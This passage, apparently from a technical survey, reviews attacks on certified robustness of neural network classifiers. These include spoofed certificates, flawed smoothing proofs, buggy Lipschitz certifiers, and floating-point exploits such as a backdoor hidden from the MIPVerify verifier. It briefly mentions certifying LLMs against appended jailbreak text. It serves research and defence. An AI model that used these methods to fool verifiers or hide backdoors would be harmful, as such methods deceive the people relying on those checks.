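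The same attack also works against certificates that involve no sampling. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked networks trained with interval bounds, at an L∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Nine small networks gave correct, certified predictions on an average of 27.9% of unaltered images, while the attack produced wrong, certified predictions on 33.1%.

### Smaller changes on ImageNet

*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2025) shows that spoofing can work with much smaller changes. Its attack, GhostCert, divides the picture into regions along natural boundaries and changes only the five that matter most to the network's decision. It keeps the total L2 change within a fixed limit, set between 2 and 10.

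One of Vo and colleagues' images had a certified radius of 0.40 before the attack. The Shadow Attack needed a change of size 13.28 to get a wrong class certified at radius 1.14, while GhostCert got one certified at radius 1.23 with a change of size 4. Spread evenly over an ImageNet image, a change of size 4 would be about 2.6 levels per value on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 5 levels if the selected regions filled a quarter of the picture. A radius of 1.23 is the largest that the 1,000 noisy copies Vo and colleagues used can give at σ = 0.5. If that was the noise level for this image, the model must have assigned the wrong class to every copy.

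For each network and noise level, the experiments used 100 images that the network had classified correctly and certified. The hardest test was to get a certificate for one particular wrong class. At σ = 0.25, against three networks that vote together, GhostCert succeeded on more than 80% of images and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%. More noise made this harder. In a smaller test on 20 images at σ = 0.5, GhostCert succeeded on 30% with a change of size 10 and on none with a change of size 2.

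When the attacker accepted any wrong class, close to 100% of attacks on the same three networks at σ = 0.25 succeeded. Vo and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the classifier does not certify the original class, even if it abstains, so this figure is less alarming than it sounds. Still, an abstention can harm someone who depends on the system, and attacks that failed to spoof a certificate often caused an abstention. With a single network, σ = 0.5 and changes of size 2, 84% of attacks aimed at a particular wrong class made the classifier abstain.

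The spoofed radii often matched or exceeded those of the original images, but were smaller for the three networks at σ = 1. The strongest defence was DensePure, which uses a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. When any wrong class counted as a success, GhostCert still succeeded against DensePure 30% to 100% of the time, depending on the size of the change.

In Vo and colleagues' user study, participants saw a GhostCert image next to a Shadow Attack image and chose the more natural one. Between 58% and 74% chose GhostCert, depending on the size of the change. This shows that GhostCert hides its changes better than the earlier attack. Vo and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but the study didn't test whether people can tell GhostCert images from the originals.

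### Using certificates to find smaller attacks

Certificates can also help an attacker who wants to make the smallest possible change to the input. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that uses certificates in two stages.

In the first stage, the attacker looks for any input that changes the prediction. If the current input has a certified radius of 0.5, no input within 0.5 of it changes the prediction, so the attacker skips that region and steps further away. Once the prediction has changed, the attacker starts the second stage and tries to get as close to the original image as possible. If the altered image has a certified radius of 0.2 for the wrong class, the attacker can move it almost 0.2 towards the original and be sure that the prediction will stay wrong. The attacker repeats this until the steps become negligible.

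Overall, the attack found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. The table compares it with projected gradient descent, the standard attack from the first section, on smoothed classifiers at σ = 0.5. The comparison included three other attacks, so the shares in the fourth column need not add up to 100%.

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Share of its successes with the smallest change | Median L2 change |
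|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Guided by certificates | 90% | 73% | 2.02 |
| MNIST | Projected gradient descent | 91% | 19% | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | Guided by certificates | 91% | 87% | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Projected gradient descent | 92% | 4% | 0.92 |
| ImageNet | Guided by certificates | 63% | 84% | 1.14 |
| ImageNet | Projected gradient descent | 82% | 13% | 2.05 |

The large advantage on ImageNet is partly misleading because the medians include only successful attacks, and the guided attack failed on 37% of the images, probably the hard ones. On the other two datasets, the success rates are nearly equal, so the comparison is fairer. The guided attack was also about four times as fast on CIFAR-10, at 0.53 seconds per image.

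Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping certificates confidential. They add that hiding the radius is not enough if the system publishes its class probabilities, because anyone who knows σ can calculate the radius from them. Secrecy would hinder an outsider, but an attacker who has the network can run the certifier too. Certificates are supposed to hold against that attacker, and they did here, since every successful change was larger than the original image's certified radius. The attack can also help defenders estimate an image's true radius, which lies between the certified radius and the size of the successful change. On CIFAR-10, that change was typically 56% larger than the certified radius.

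### Do these attacks refute certification?

None of these attacks contradicts the theorem, and the papers presenting all three acknowledge this. The altered image lies outside the original's certified ball, so the original's certificate does not cover it. The altered image's own certificate is also valid, because the prediction is constant near that image.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend certification in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*. They argue that robustness to small Lp changes is a minimum requirement for using a network where security matters, since a network that fails under tiny changes is unlikely to withstand larger ones. They also distinguish certifying a test set from checking each input in use and abstaining when the check fails. Checking each input gives the conditional guarantee described earlier, and spoofing doesn't weaken that guarantee for any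 attacker who stays within ε.

This defence succeeds for the theorem but not for a common practice, which is to treat a certificate as a sign that a label is secure. Ghiasi and colleagues aimed their attack at systems that do this, and it works against them. A large radius does not make a prediction more trustworthy if the attacker can make large changes. However, the r + s inequality implies that if the system accepts only inputs with a certified radius of at least s, an attacker has to move the image by more than s beyond its original ball. This rules out the smallest attacks, such as those that Cullen and colleagues found. GhostCert shows that the remaining attacks can still be hard to see.

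### When the ball is too large

A large enough ball around an input contains other inputs whose true label is different. If the network classifies the center correctly and its prediction is certified for the whole ball, the network is provably wrong on those other inputs. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on MNIST's handwritten digits.

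One test used a network with 87% certified accuracy at an L∞ radius of 0.4, with pixel values from 0 to 1. That radius lets an attacker change every black pixel to a grey of 0.4 and every white pixel to a grey of 0.6, which almost erases the digit. The attacker can then use the remaining contrast to draw a different digit.

Certificates this large are possible because any two different, purely black-and-white digit images differ by the full range, 1, in at least one pixel, so their balls of radius 0.4 never overlap. A network can therefore give every image in a ball the same class, whatever people see in those images, and still give other balls different classes. At radius 0.5, all the balls contain the same uniform grey image, so they can't have different classes.

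Tramèr and colleagues made their altered digits in two ways. An automated method took a test digit, found the most similar training image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and moved the test digit towards it as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled both altered and unaltered digits. They were reliable judges, agreeing unanimously on 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

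At the limit of 0.4, at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new label for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones. The certified network mostly kept its original answers, as the proof guaranteed. On the 100 automated images, its predictions matched the old labels 96% of the time but the human judges' labels 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched the judges' labels 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

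The proof is still correct, since it concerns the network's output and not what people see. But it doesn't show that the constant prediction is right throughout the ball, because the calculation of certified accuracy assumes that the original image's label applies there. The 87% correctly measures stability on the test images, but not the network's accuracy on everything within 0.4 of them.

Training for robustness can make this kind of error more common. Tramèr and colleagues also altered digits within a limit of 0.3 and tested networks on those that people now read as a different digit. An ordinary network classified 33% of them as people now did, while a network adversarially trained at that limit classified none that way. Adding small rotations and shifts during training helped, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than an ordinary one. *On the Effect of Adversarial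 Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, a 2023 follow-up, found that training on both kinds of adversarial example at once gave fairly high robustness to both. It used human labels because an earlier method for generating such images did not determine the new labels correctly.

Choosing a better radius does not fully solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues replace the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using an L2 change of size 19. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A network robust at radius 19 has to label the pineapple a goldfinch, while one robust only at a smaller radius may misclassify the photograph under harmless noise. A distance measure that always ranked images as people do would avoid this, but they prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could classify every image by finding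 the nearest labelled example.

Certificates for photographs are mostly too small for this to matter yet. The usual ImageNet radius of 1 is a nineteenth the size of the goldfinch change. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually certify at L∞ radii of up to 8/255, while Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled human labellers. They also cite a change of 16/255 that made an ImageNet cat look like a shower curtain, so L∞ radii could not grow much before this mattered.

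With text, adding just a few words can change the correct label. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) discusses certificates against text that an attacker adds to the end of a prompt. A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful, but a few added words telling the model not to answer can make it reasonably harmless. A certificate that the prompt will still be classified as "harmful" whatever those words are would then guarantee a mistake. The paper therefore recommends tuning such defences so that their certified radii don't become too large.

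### Are a verifier's counterexamples real errors?

An ambiguous label can also make a network look worse than it is. When a complete verifier does not certify an input, it can produce a counterexample, which is another input in the ball with a different predicted class. The counterexample counts against the network even if the new prediction is reasonable. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, measures how often this happens. It defines a real error as a prediction that a domain expert would reject, but it uses other networks in place of experts, nine on MNIST and thirteen on CIFAR-10. A label counts as reasonable if about 30% of these networks predicted it.

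By this standard, 6.9% of the counterexamples for one MNIST network and 1.95% of those for one CIFAR-10 network were not real errors. Afzal and colleagues present these as figures for the whole datasets, but their counts for all the networks tested give 5.7% for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10. They then checked the counterexamples for the first two networks by eye and found that the stand-in networks had missed many that were not real errors. The corrected counts are 79 of 695 for MNIST, or 11.4% (the paper prints 12.86%), and 35 of 615 for CIFAR-10, or 5.7%.

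These cases differ from the grey digits that Tramèr and colleagues made. The MNIST counterexamples checked by eye had an L∞ limit of only 0.03, too small to redraw a digit. Most of the digits were probably ambiguous before they were changed, such as a 0 that looked like a 6.

Afzal and colleagues conclude that standard robustness checks can be too strict, so that verifiers fail to approve networks an expert would trust, but their results suggest that the effect is small. When they allowed the network any label that the stand-in networks considered reasonable for the original image, the number of certified MNIST images rose from 294 to 307 out of 993. Nearly all the images that failed the strict test also failed the lenient one, so most of the missing certificates reflected real weaknesses in the network.

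## Can the proof, the sampling or the program behind a certificate be wrong?

All three can be wrong. A false certificate covers a ball in which the prediction changes, so an attacker can succeed without leaving the ball. The spoofed certificates in the previous section, by contrast, were true statements about altered images. Randomized smoothing allows a small rate of false certificates by design, and researchers have traced others to gaps in proofs or bugs in code. Nearly all of these errors would occur even with exact arithmetic.

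### The error rate of randomized smoothing

A smoothing certifier uses random sampling to compute a lower confidence bound on the winning class's probability p. The bound exceeds the true p in at most a fraction α of samplings, where α is usually 0.001. If p is 0.9 and the certifier draws the usual 100,000 noisy copies of the input, the winning class gets about 90,000 votes, with a standard deviation of about 95, and the bound is typically about 0.897. The bound exceeds 0.9 only if the class gets at least about 290 more votes than expected, which happens about once in 1,000 samplings.

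On a test set of 10,000 images, this allows an average of up to 10 bounds that are too high. Probably fewer certificates than that are false, though nobody can tell which ones. The radius formula assumes the least robust network consistent with p, whereas a real network is often stable somewhat beyond the certified radius.

Even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 3.8σ at these settings. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) call the resulting sudden drop in certified accuracy a "waterfall". The CIFAR-10 results in *Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) show this drop for standard smoothing at σ = 0.12. Certified accuracy falls from 59.7% at radius 0.25 to zero at radius 0.5, because the largest possible radius is 0.46.

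Hu and colleagues consider an error rate of 0.1% too high. Lowering α to 10⁻⁷ makes the chance that at least one of 10,000 bounds is too high at most 0.1%, and reduces the largest possible radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

### Rerunning the certifier

The error rate applies to a single sampling per image. Suppose an image lies exactly on the smoothed classifier's decision boundary, where two classes have a probability of one half each. Any certificate for this image is false, and one run of the certifier issues one with a probability of about 0.1%. Someone who runs the certifier k times and keeps the best result gets a false certificate with probability

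1 − (1 − α)ᵏ,

which is 9.5% for 100 runs and 63% for 1,000. At the 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image that Cohen and colleagues reported, 1,000 runs take about four hours.

Adding noisy copies until the bound is high enough has the same effect. Either practice is legitimate if the person fixes the maximum number of attempts in advance and divides α by it. Otherwise, the published α does not describe the procedure that produced the certificate.

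### Predicting the vote

Bhardwaj and colleagues found that drawing 100,000 copies took about 11.5 seconds per image, so they trained a second network to predict each class's share of the votes from the original image alone. Certification then takes 18 to 25 milliseconds. A real vote of 100 copies still chooses the class, and the program abstains if the predictor's top class differs. Otherwise, it multiplies the predicted share by 100,000 and puts the result into the usual formula for the lower confidence bound, as if it were an actual vote count.

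That formula is valid only for counts of independent random draws. A predicted count estimates the result of draws that nobody made for this image, so the bound's error rate is unknown and α no longer limits it. The predictor is also an ordinary network with no certificate of its own, so an attacker could try to fool it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the predicted radii with sampled ones, counting only radii of at least 0.25. Depending on the predictor and the noise level, the predicted radius exceeded the sampled one for 18.7% to 22.9% of the test images, by an average of 27% to 37%. They point out that such a radius may still be below the theoretical one, because more copies would raise the sampled radius. But at σ = 0.5, their smallest predictor overestimated radii that averaged 0.76 by about 0.2, and using an unlimited number of copies instead of 100,000 would typically add only about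 0.01 to a radius of that size. Some of the overestimated radii may still be true, but smoothing does not prove them.

Certified accuracy hides the problem because the predictor also underestimates many radii, and the errors partly cancel. At σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5, the predictor gives a certified accuracy of 43.1%, compared with 42.7% for real sampling. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates need stronger mathematical support. A fast predictor could still help decide which images are worth sampling.

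### A proof that needed the same noise everywhere

The standard smoothing proof compares noisy copies of the original input with noisy copies of the altered input, and it assumes that both sets have the same noise level σ. Some methods instead vary σ with the input, because large noise gives larger radii far from a decision boundary, while small noise preserves accuracy close to one. Súkeník and colleagues examined four such works from 2020 and 2021, none of which had yet been accepted for publication, and concluded that three gave invalid certificates.

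For each test image, those three methods searched for the σ that gave the largest radius, then put that σ into the standard formula. They did not account for the classifier running the same search on the altered image, where it might choose a different σ. The formula does not apply in that case.

In Súkeník and colleagues' counterexample, a base network with two inputs assigns class 1 inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and class 0 everywhere else. At the point (50, 0), class 0 wins almost every vote, and a larger σ always gives a larger radius, so the search keeps raising σ. At σ = 50, the formula gives a radius of about 180, so the certified ball includes the origin. But at the origin, a search that starts from σ = 0.25 gets a larger radius by lowering σ, so it ends below 0.25, where class 1 wins nearly every vote. The prediction therefore changes inside the ball, so the certificate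 is false. If the classifier had used σ = 50 at both points, class 0 would have won at the origin too, and the certificate would have been true.

This example is extreme, as Súkeník and colleagues admit, but in high dimensions even a slight difference in σ is enough to invalidate the proof. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 27.7, give or take 0.35. If σ is 5% smaller, the noise moves the image by about 26.3, give or take a similar amount. The two ranges hardly overlap, so a network could assign most copies with the larger noise to one class and most copies with the smaller noise to another, even if the image itself were unchanged. For a CIFAR-10 image with p = 0.999, Súkeník and colleagues proved that no certificate can cover an altered image whose σ is more than 4.7% smaller. On ImageNet, the limit is 0.6%. None of the three methods ensured that σ stayed within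 such limits.

Alfarra and colleagues, who wrote one of the three works, acknowledged the gap in a later version and closed it by giving the classifier a memory. After certifying an image, the classifier gives every later input in that image's ball the same class. It also trims new balls so that they don't overlap old ones. Súkeník and colleagues object that the guarantee holds only within one session. Two phones running the same classifier could issue conflicting certificates, and the answers depend on the order in which images arrive.

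The memory also makes the smoothing formula irrelevant. The CIFAR-10 test images are so far apart that the classifier could reserve a ball of radius 4 or 5 around each one and probably never find two that overlap. It would then report a very large certified radius for every image without measuring anything about the network.

The fourth work, by Wang and colleagues, avoids the gap. It divides the input space into regions, uses one σ throughout each region and keeps every certified ball inside a single region. Its answers also depend on the order of the inputs.

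Súkeník and colleagues' own repair lets σ change only slowly, by about 1% or 2% per unit of distance. This limits how much σ can differ at any altered image, and they compute the radius for the worst σ within that limit. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the method beat constant noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25 but generally did worse at higher noise levels. They conclude that varying the noise has limited potential to improve on constant noise.

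### Bugs in the code for globally robust networks

A certificate can be wrong even when the proof behind it is correct, because the program that applies the proof may have a bug. In 2021, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published a method for training globally robust networks, which abstain whenever they cannot certify their answer. Tobler, Syeda and Murray examined the accompanying code and found three faults that an attacker could exploit (*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, 2025).

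The most damaging fault makes the computed Lipschitz constant L too small for networks with small weights. If L is half its true value, the certified radius is twice as large as it should be.

To demonstrate this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% clean accuracy and no special robustness. They then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. The two changes cancel, so the network's real robustness stays about the same. But the certifier now reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1.58, or 9,842 of the 10,000 test images. The researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of those images, so the network's true robust accuracy was at most about 12%.

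The bug is in a safeguard against division by zero. To compute L, the code repeatedly multiplies a vector by a layer's weights, then scales it back to length 1 by dividing it by its length plus 10⁻⁹. The added 10⁻⁹ is harmless unless the length is tiny. Suppose the layer has a single weight of 10⁻⁵. Each step multiplies the vector by that weight twice, so a vector of length 1 shrinks to 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing by 10⁻¹⁰ would restore its length to 1, but the code divides by 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ and leaves it at 0.09. The vector shrinks further at every step, and the constant computed for this layer is about 6% too low. Smaller weights make the error much larger.

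Someone could exploit this by publishing a network with rescaled weights and advertising its robustness. Anyone who checked the claim with Leino and colleagues' certifier would get the inflated figure.

The second fault is that the code skips any rival whose score equals the top score, when it should compare the top score with every rival's. If all the scores are equal, no rivals are left to compare, and the code certifies the input at any radius even though the input lies exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can use gradients to search for such an input, and Tobler and colleagues found some for networks trained on three datasets. They reported both bugs to the developers. The third fault is a rounding error that turns L into zero when the weights are extremely small.

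### Approaching the Lipschitz constant from below or above

Even without these bugs, Leino and colleagues' design did not guarantee a sound result. A layer's Lipschitz constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its matrix M can stretch a vector. The code estimates this with the power method, which starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by MᵀM, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. The vector turns towards the direction that M stretches most, and the estimate is the factor by which M stretches the current vector. M cannot stretch any vector by more than its spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below. If the method stops early, L is too small and the radius is too large.

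Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues introduced in 2023, approaches the spectral norm of a matrix M from above. It replaces M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm, and repeats this step n times. It then computes the Frobenius norm of the result (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) and takes the 2ⁿ-th root to undo the squaring. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so the method gives an upper bound whenever it stops.

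For example, suppose M leaves one direction unchanged and shrinks the other to 0.9 of its length, so its true norm is 1. The power method starts from a vector halfway between the two directions.

| Steps | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.951 | 1.345 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 1.134 |
| 2 | 0.971 | 1.046 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 1.011 |

The certifier multiplies the layers' constants together, so small errors compound. With eight such layers and three steps, the power method makes the certified radius about 19% too large, while Gram iteration makes it about 8% too small. If the power method starts exactly in the direction that shrinks, its estimate stays at 0.9 however long it runs, but this almost never happens with a random start.

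Some networks with built-in Lipschitz limits have a similar weakness. Brau and colleagues describe one design that divides a layer's weights by a power-method estimate of their norm, and another that uses a training penalty to push each weight matrix towards being orthogonal without guaranteeing that it gets there. In either case, a certificate that assumes a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 is unproven. LipNeXt avoids this problem because its training keeps the matrices orthogonal at every step.

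### A certifier with machine-checked code

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks whether a program meets its specification. The specification is the definition of robustness, which requires that if the program certifies an output, every input within the stated L2 distance gives the same class. The program computes the Lipschitz constants once, using Gram iteration and exact fractions, and then certifies each output in about 8 milliseconds. To keep the fractions manageable, it truncates numbers to 16 decimal places and adds a proven limit on the resulting error.

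The table compares the certified accuracy it gives with the figure from Leino and colleagues' code for the same networks.

| Dataset and L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Dafny certifier | Leino and colleagues' code | Time to compute the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 95.41% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 79.57% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 36.17% | 19 hours |

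The differences are tiny, so the faults hardly affect normally trained networks, but they matter when whoever supplies the network or the input wants to deceive. Tobler and colleagues consider the original code good enough for training but recommend a verified certifier for safety-critical use.

The Dafny program greatly restricts the choice of network, because it handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Its CIFAR-10 figure is less than half of LipNeXt's 81.7% at the same radius. Its proof also assumes a few standard mathematical facts and that the network runs in exact arithmetic, which no deployed network does.

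### Wrong answers in the verifier competition

Few certifiers have machine-checked code, so users mostly depend on testing. The largest public test is a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, which had thirteen tools and 3,618 problems. Each problem is to determine whether a property, such as robustness within a given ball, holds for a given network. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero.

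The organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. When one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the second must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. If the counterexample is valid, the first tool loses points. A false proof is therefore penalised only if a competitor finds a counterexample. Test designers can avoid this problem by building networks with a known but well-hidden counterexample, so that any reported proof is certainly false. The 2026 competition included 60 problems from SoundnessBench, a benchmark for testing verifiers.

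The penalty discourages guessing but does not exclude unsound tools, because an answer that is right more than 93.75% of the time still gains points on average. One entrant, SobolBox, searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, and may report that a property holds if it finds none. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On larger networks, NNV, which came fifth, can use a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. A tool that solved a problem in the competition therefore may not have produced a proof.

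A high rank doesn't show that a tool's code has been verified either. The second-placed tool, vibecheck, was built over two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Bugs can also cause errors in the other direction. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug made the tool's counterexamples invalid, and it came last. Another entrant, ACT, includes a test that runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results stay within the tool's computed bounds. A result outside those bounds proves that the tool is unsound, but the test can't prove that it is sound.

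Until 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the problem's limits by a small tolerance. One tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample just outside the permitted ball, and both answers could count as correct. Under the new rules, the input must lie exactly within the limits. If the network's output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.

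## How can rounding error make a certificate false?

Computers round the result of almost every calculation, while the proofs behind most certificates assume exact arithmetic. The errors are usually tiny, but a certificate covers every input in a ball, and even a small error can make that ball include an input with a different prediction. Researchers have found such inputs for ordinary classifiers and also built networks whose certificates are badly wrong.

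### Floating-point numbers

Neural networks compute with floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, a significand that holds its leading digits, and an exponent that sets the position of the point. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits in the significand, or about seven decimal digits. The 64-bit format keeps 53, or about sixteen decimal digits.

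Because the number of digits is fixed, the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow as the numbers get larger. In the 32-bit format, neighbours just above 1 are about 0.0000001 apart. Just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, they are 2 apart, so the format can't store 16,777,217. When a result falls between two neighbours, the computer normally rounds to the nearer one. If the result is exactly halfway, it rounds to the one whose last binary digit is 0.

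The order of a calculation can therefore change its result. In 32-bit arithmetic,

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

On the left, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so the 1 is lost before the subtraction. On the right, the large numbers cancel first and the 1 remains. A single neuron may add up thousands of products, and different programs add them in different orders.

### Where rounding enters

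Rounding can affect the network's scores, the certified radius and the size of the attacker's change, all of which are needed to check a certificate against an attack.

Rounding in the scores can change the prediction itself. In the 32-bit format, numbers near 10 are about 0.000001 apart, so two scores that differ by less than this can come out equal or in the wrong order.

Rounding in the certifier's arithmetic can make the certified radius too large. The linear classifier in the first section has a true L2 radius of 8/5 = 1.6 at the point (3, 1). The number 1.6 has no finite binary expansion, so the 32-bit floating-point format rounds it up to about 1.600000024. A ball of that radius extends slightly past the decision boundary, so the certificate is false. Rounding down would have made the certificate true, with a negligible loss of radius.

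Tobler and colleagues' certifier uses exact fractions, which prevent this error but don't prevent rounding in the network's scores. Rounding during training can also matter. Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt saves computation by using reduced precision to maintain its constraint on the weights, so its Lipschitz constant is only as reliable as that arithmetic.

Finally, rounding can make an attacker's change look smaller than it is. Suppose the change alters one value by 1 and another 3,071 values by 0.0002 each. A program adds the squares one at a time in 32-bit arithmetic, starting with the largest. Each time it adds one of the smaller squares, 0.00000004, the total rounds back to 1. The program therefore reports an L2 size of exactly 1, while the true size is about 1.00006.

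### Networks built to deceive a verifier

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) designed networks to exploit the order of addition in MIPVerify. This complete verifier turns a robustness question into an optimisation problem and passes it to a general-purpose solver. They chose the network's structure and weights and left the verifier unchanged.

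The main part of their network is a neuron that works as a switch. For some inputs it computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is a huge weight, such as 2⁶⁰. The deployed network adds the 1 last and correctly gets 1, so the switch turns on. If the verifier's solver adds the 1 to ω first, the 1 is lost to rounding, even in 64-bit arithmetic, and the result is 0. The verifier then wrongly treats the switch as permanently off and misses everything the switch controls.

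Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 settings of this small network with three different solvers. The network was not robust in any of them, yet all three solvers reported every time that no adversarial example existed. A weight of 2⁶⁰ would look suspicious on inspection, so the researchers also replaced it with smaller weights spread over 20 or 50 layers. Weights of only about 6.5 in each of 20 layers multiply to 2⁵⁴. The verifier still missed the adversarial examples in nearly every test of these disguised networks.

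They then used the switch to hide a backdoor, a secret trigger that changes a network's behaviour, in an existing MNIST classifier. The trigger is the top left pixel, which is black in every MNIST image. If it becomes brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network adds one to the digit it would have predicted. An attacker can therefore raise the error rate to 100% within an L∞ radius of 0.1. MIPVerify reported an error rate under attack of 4.38%, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

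Zombori and colleagues defended against this particular design by changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion, which left ordinary accuracy at 98.11%. The two huge weights then no longer cancelled, and they differed by far more than the 1 that rounding had removed. In about half of cases the switch stayed off permanently, which disabled the backdoor. In a case where the backdoor still worked, the verifier found it for 98.3% of the test images. The researchers expect other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

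### False certificates for a trained network

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify by altering the images rather than the network. They used small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the usual way for robustness.

Their method relies on the irregular way rounding changes a network's scores. When they changed one value of an image by up to a millionth, the scores jumped unpredictably. Every ReLU stayed on the same side of zero, so the scores would have changed linearly in exact arithmetic. These jumps are far too small to change the classification of a typical image, and matter only when an image's smallest margin in the ball is almost zero.

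To find such images, Jia and Rinard started with an ordinary image that the verifier certified and dimmed it until the verifier could barely certify it. They then used the verifier to find the image in the ball with the smallest margin, which was barely above zero, and made tiny random changes to it. If one of the rounding jumps pushed the margin below zero, the changed image was an adversarial example inside the certified ball.

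They tested 32 images from each dataset with five different programs for running the network, 320 cases in all, and succeeded in 82. CIFAR-10 accounted for 66 of the 82. One program, which runs faster but makes larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. The count might have been higher if the verifier had not run out of time in some searches before getting close enough to the boundary.

The false certificates are for the dimmed images, not the original test images, so the 82 successes don't show how often a certificate for an ordinary test image is false. This distinction matters little if an attacker can submit any input.

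An incomplete verifier was harder to exploit in this way. CROWN, which uses the linear relaxation described in the first section, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds are too loose to certify such borderline cases. To get a false certificate from CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to build a special network, as Zombori and colleagues had done. CROWN merges several layers into one before computing its bounds, while the deployed network runs them one after another, so rounding affects the two calculations differently. In the special network, one class has a fixed score of 0.0000001, and the other's score would be zero throughout the ball if there were no rounding. CROWN certified the network, but rounding raised the second score above the first in all five programs.

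### Violations just inside the radius

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for violations without using a specially built network or altering the starting images. They began with linear classifiers, whose certified radius is the exact distance to the decision boundary, so any upward rounding of the radius could make the certificate false.

Jin and colleagues first moved the input directly against the weights by the computed radius, which brought it to the boundary or extremely close. They then replaced the values of this change with floating-point numbers at most two steps away, trying thousands of combinations to find one that changed the prediction without exceeding the radius. Ordinary gradient attacks search far too coarsely to find these inputs.

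Jin and colleagues used two tests of whether a change is within the radius. Their weaker test computes the L2 norm with ordinary floating-point software, which may return too small a number, so a change outside the radius can pass. Their stronger test requires the true norm to be within the radius. Since a computer generally can't calculate the true norm exactly, they used a guaranteed upper bound on it.

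| Target | Success, norm computed in floating point | Success, true norm |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, up to 100 inputs | Just over 50% | About 5% |
| Linear classifiers for 45 pairs of MNIST digits | Up to 23.2% | Up to 0.16% |
| MNIST network with 1 hidden neuron | 2.6% | Not tested |
| MNIST network with 100 hidden neurons | 15.8% | Not tested |
| The same size, trained with positive hidden weights | 60.8% | Not tested |

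For the random classifiers, the success rate in the weaker test rose with the number of inputs and then levelled off. Jin and colleagues attribute this to rounding, which makes the computed radius too large about half the time and too small the other half. The attack can work only when the radius is too large.

The highest rate on MNIST, for telling 1 from 5, is not typical, as the median over the 45 pairs is about 2%. In the stronger test, the attack worked on only 11 of the 45 classifiers, and never on more than about three images in 2,000. Most successes in the weaker test therefore relied on an error in the measured norm. In those cases, the true change may have been slightly longer than the radius, and the certificate would still be true.

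The violations are also extremely small. One image had a certified radius of 333.6087764918925, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and an adversarial change to it measured 333.6087764918924. The certificate did not cover a change of 333.61, so the violation gives an attacker almost nothing new in practice, but it does disprove the claim that no adversarial example exists within the radius.

The network experiments used a different method because the verifiers only report whether a network is robust at a given radius. Jin and colleagues first moved each image in small steps until the prediction changed, then ran the verifier at exactly that distance. A sound verifier would never certify robustness there, but one based on an optimisation solver did so for 1,531 of 9,671 images on the ordinary network with 100 hidden neurons. These experiments used only the floating-point norm, so they do not establish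 how many of the 1,531 certificates were strictly false.

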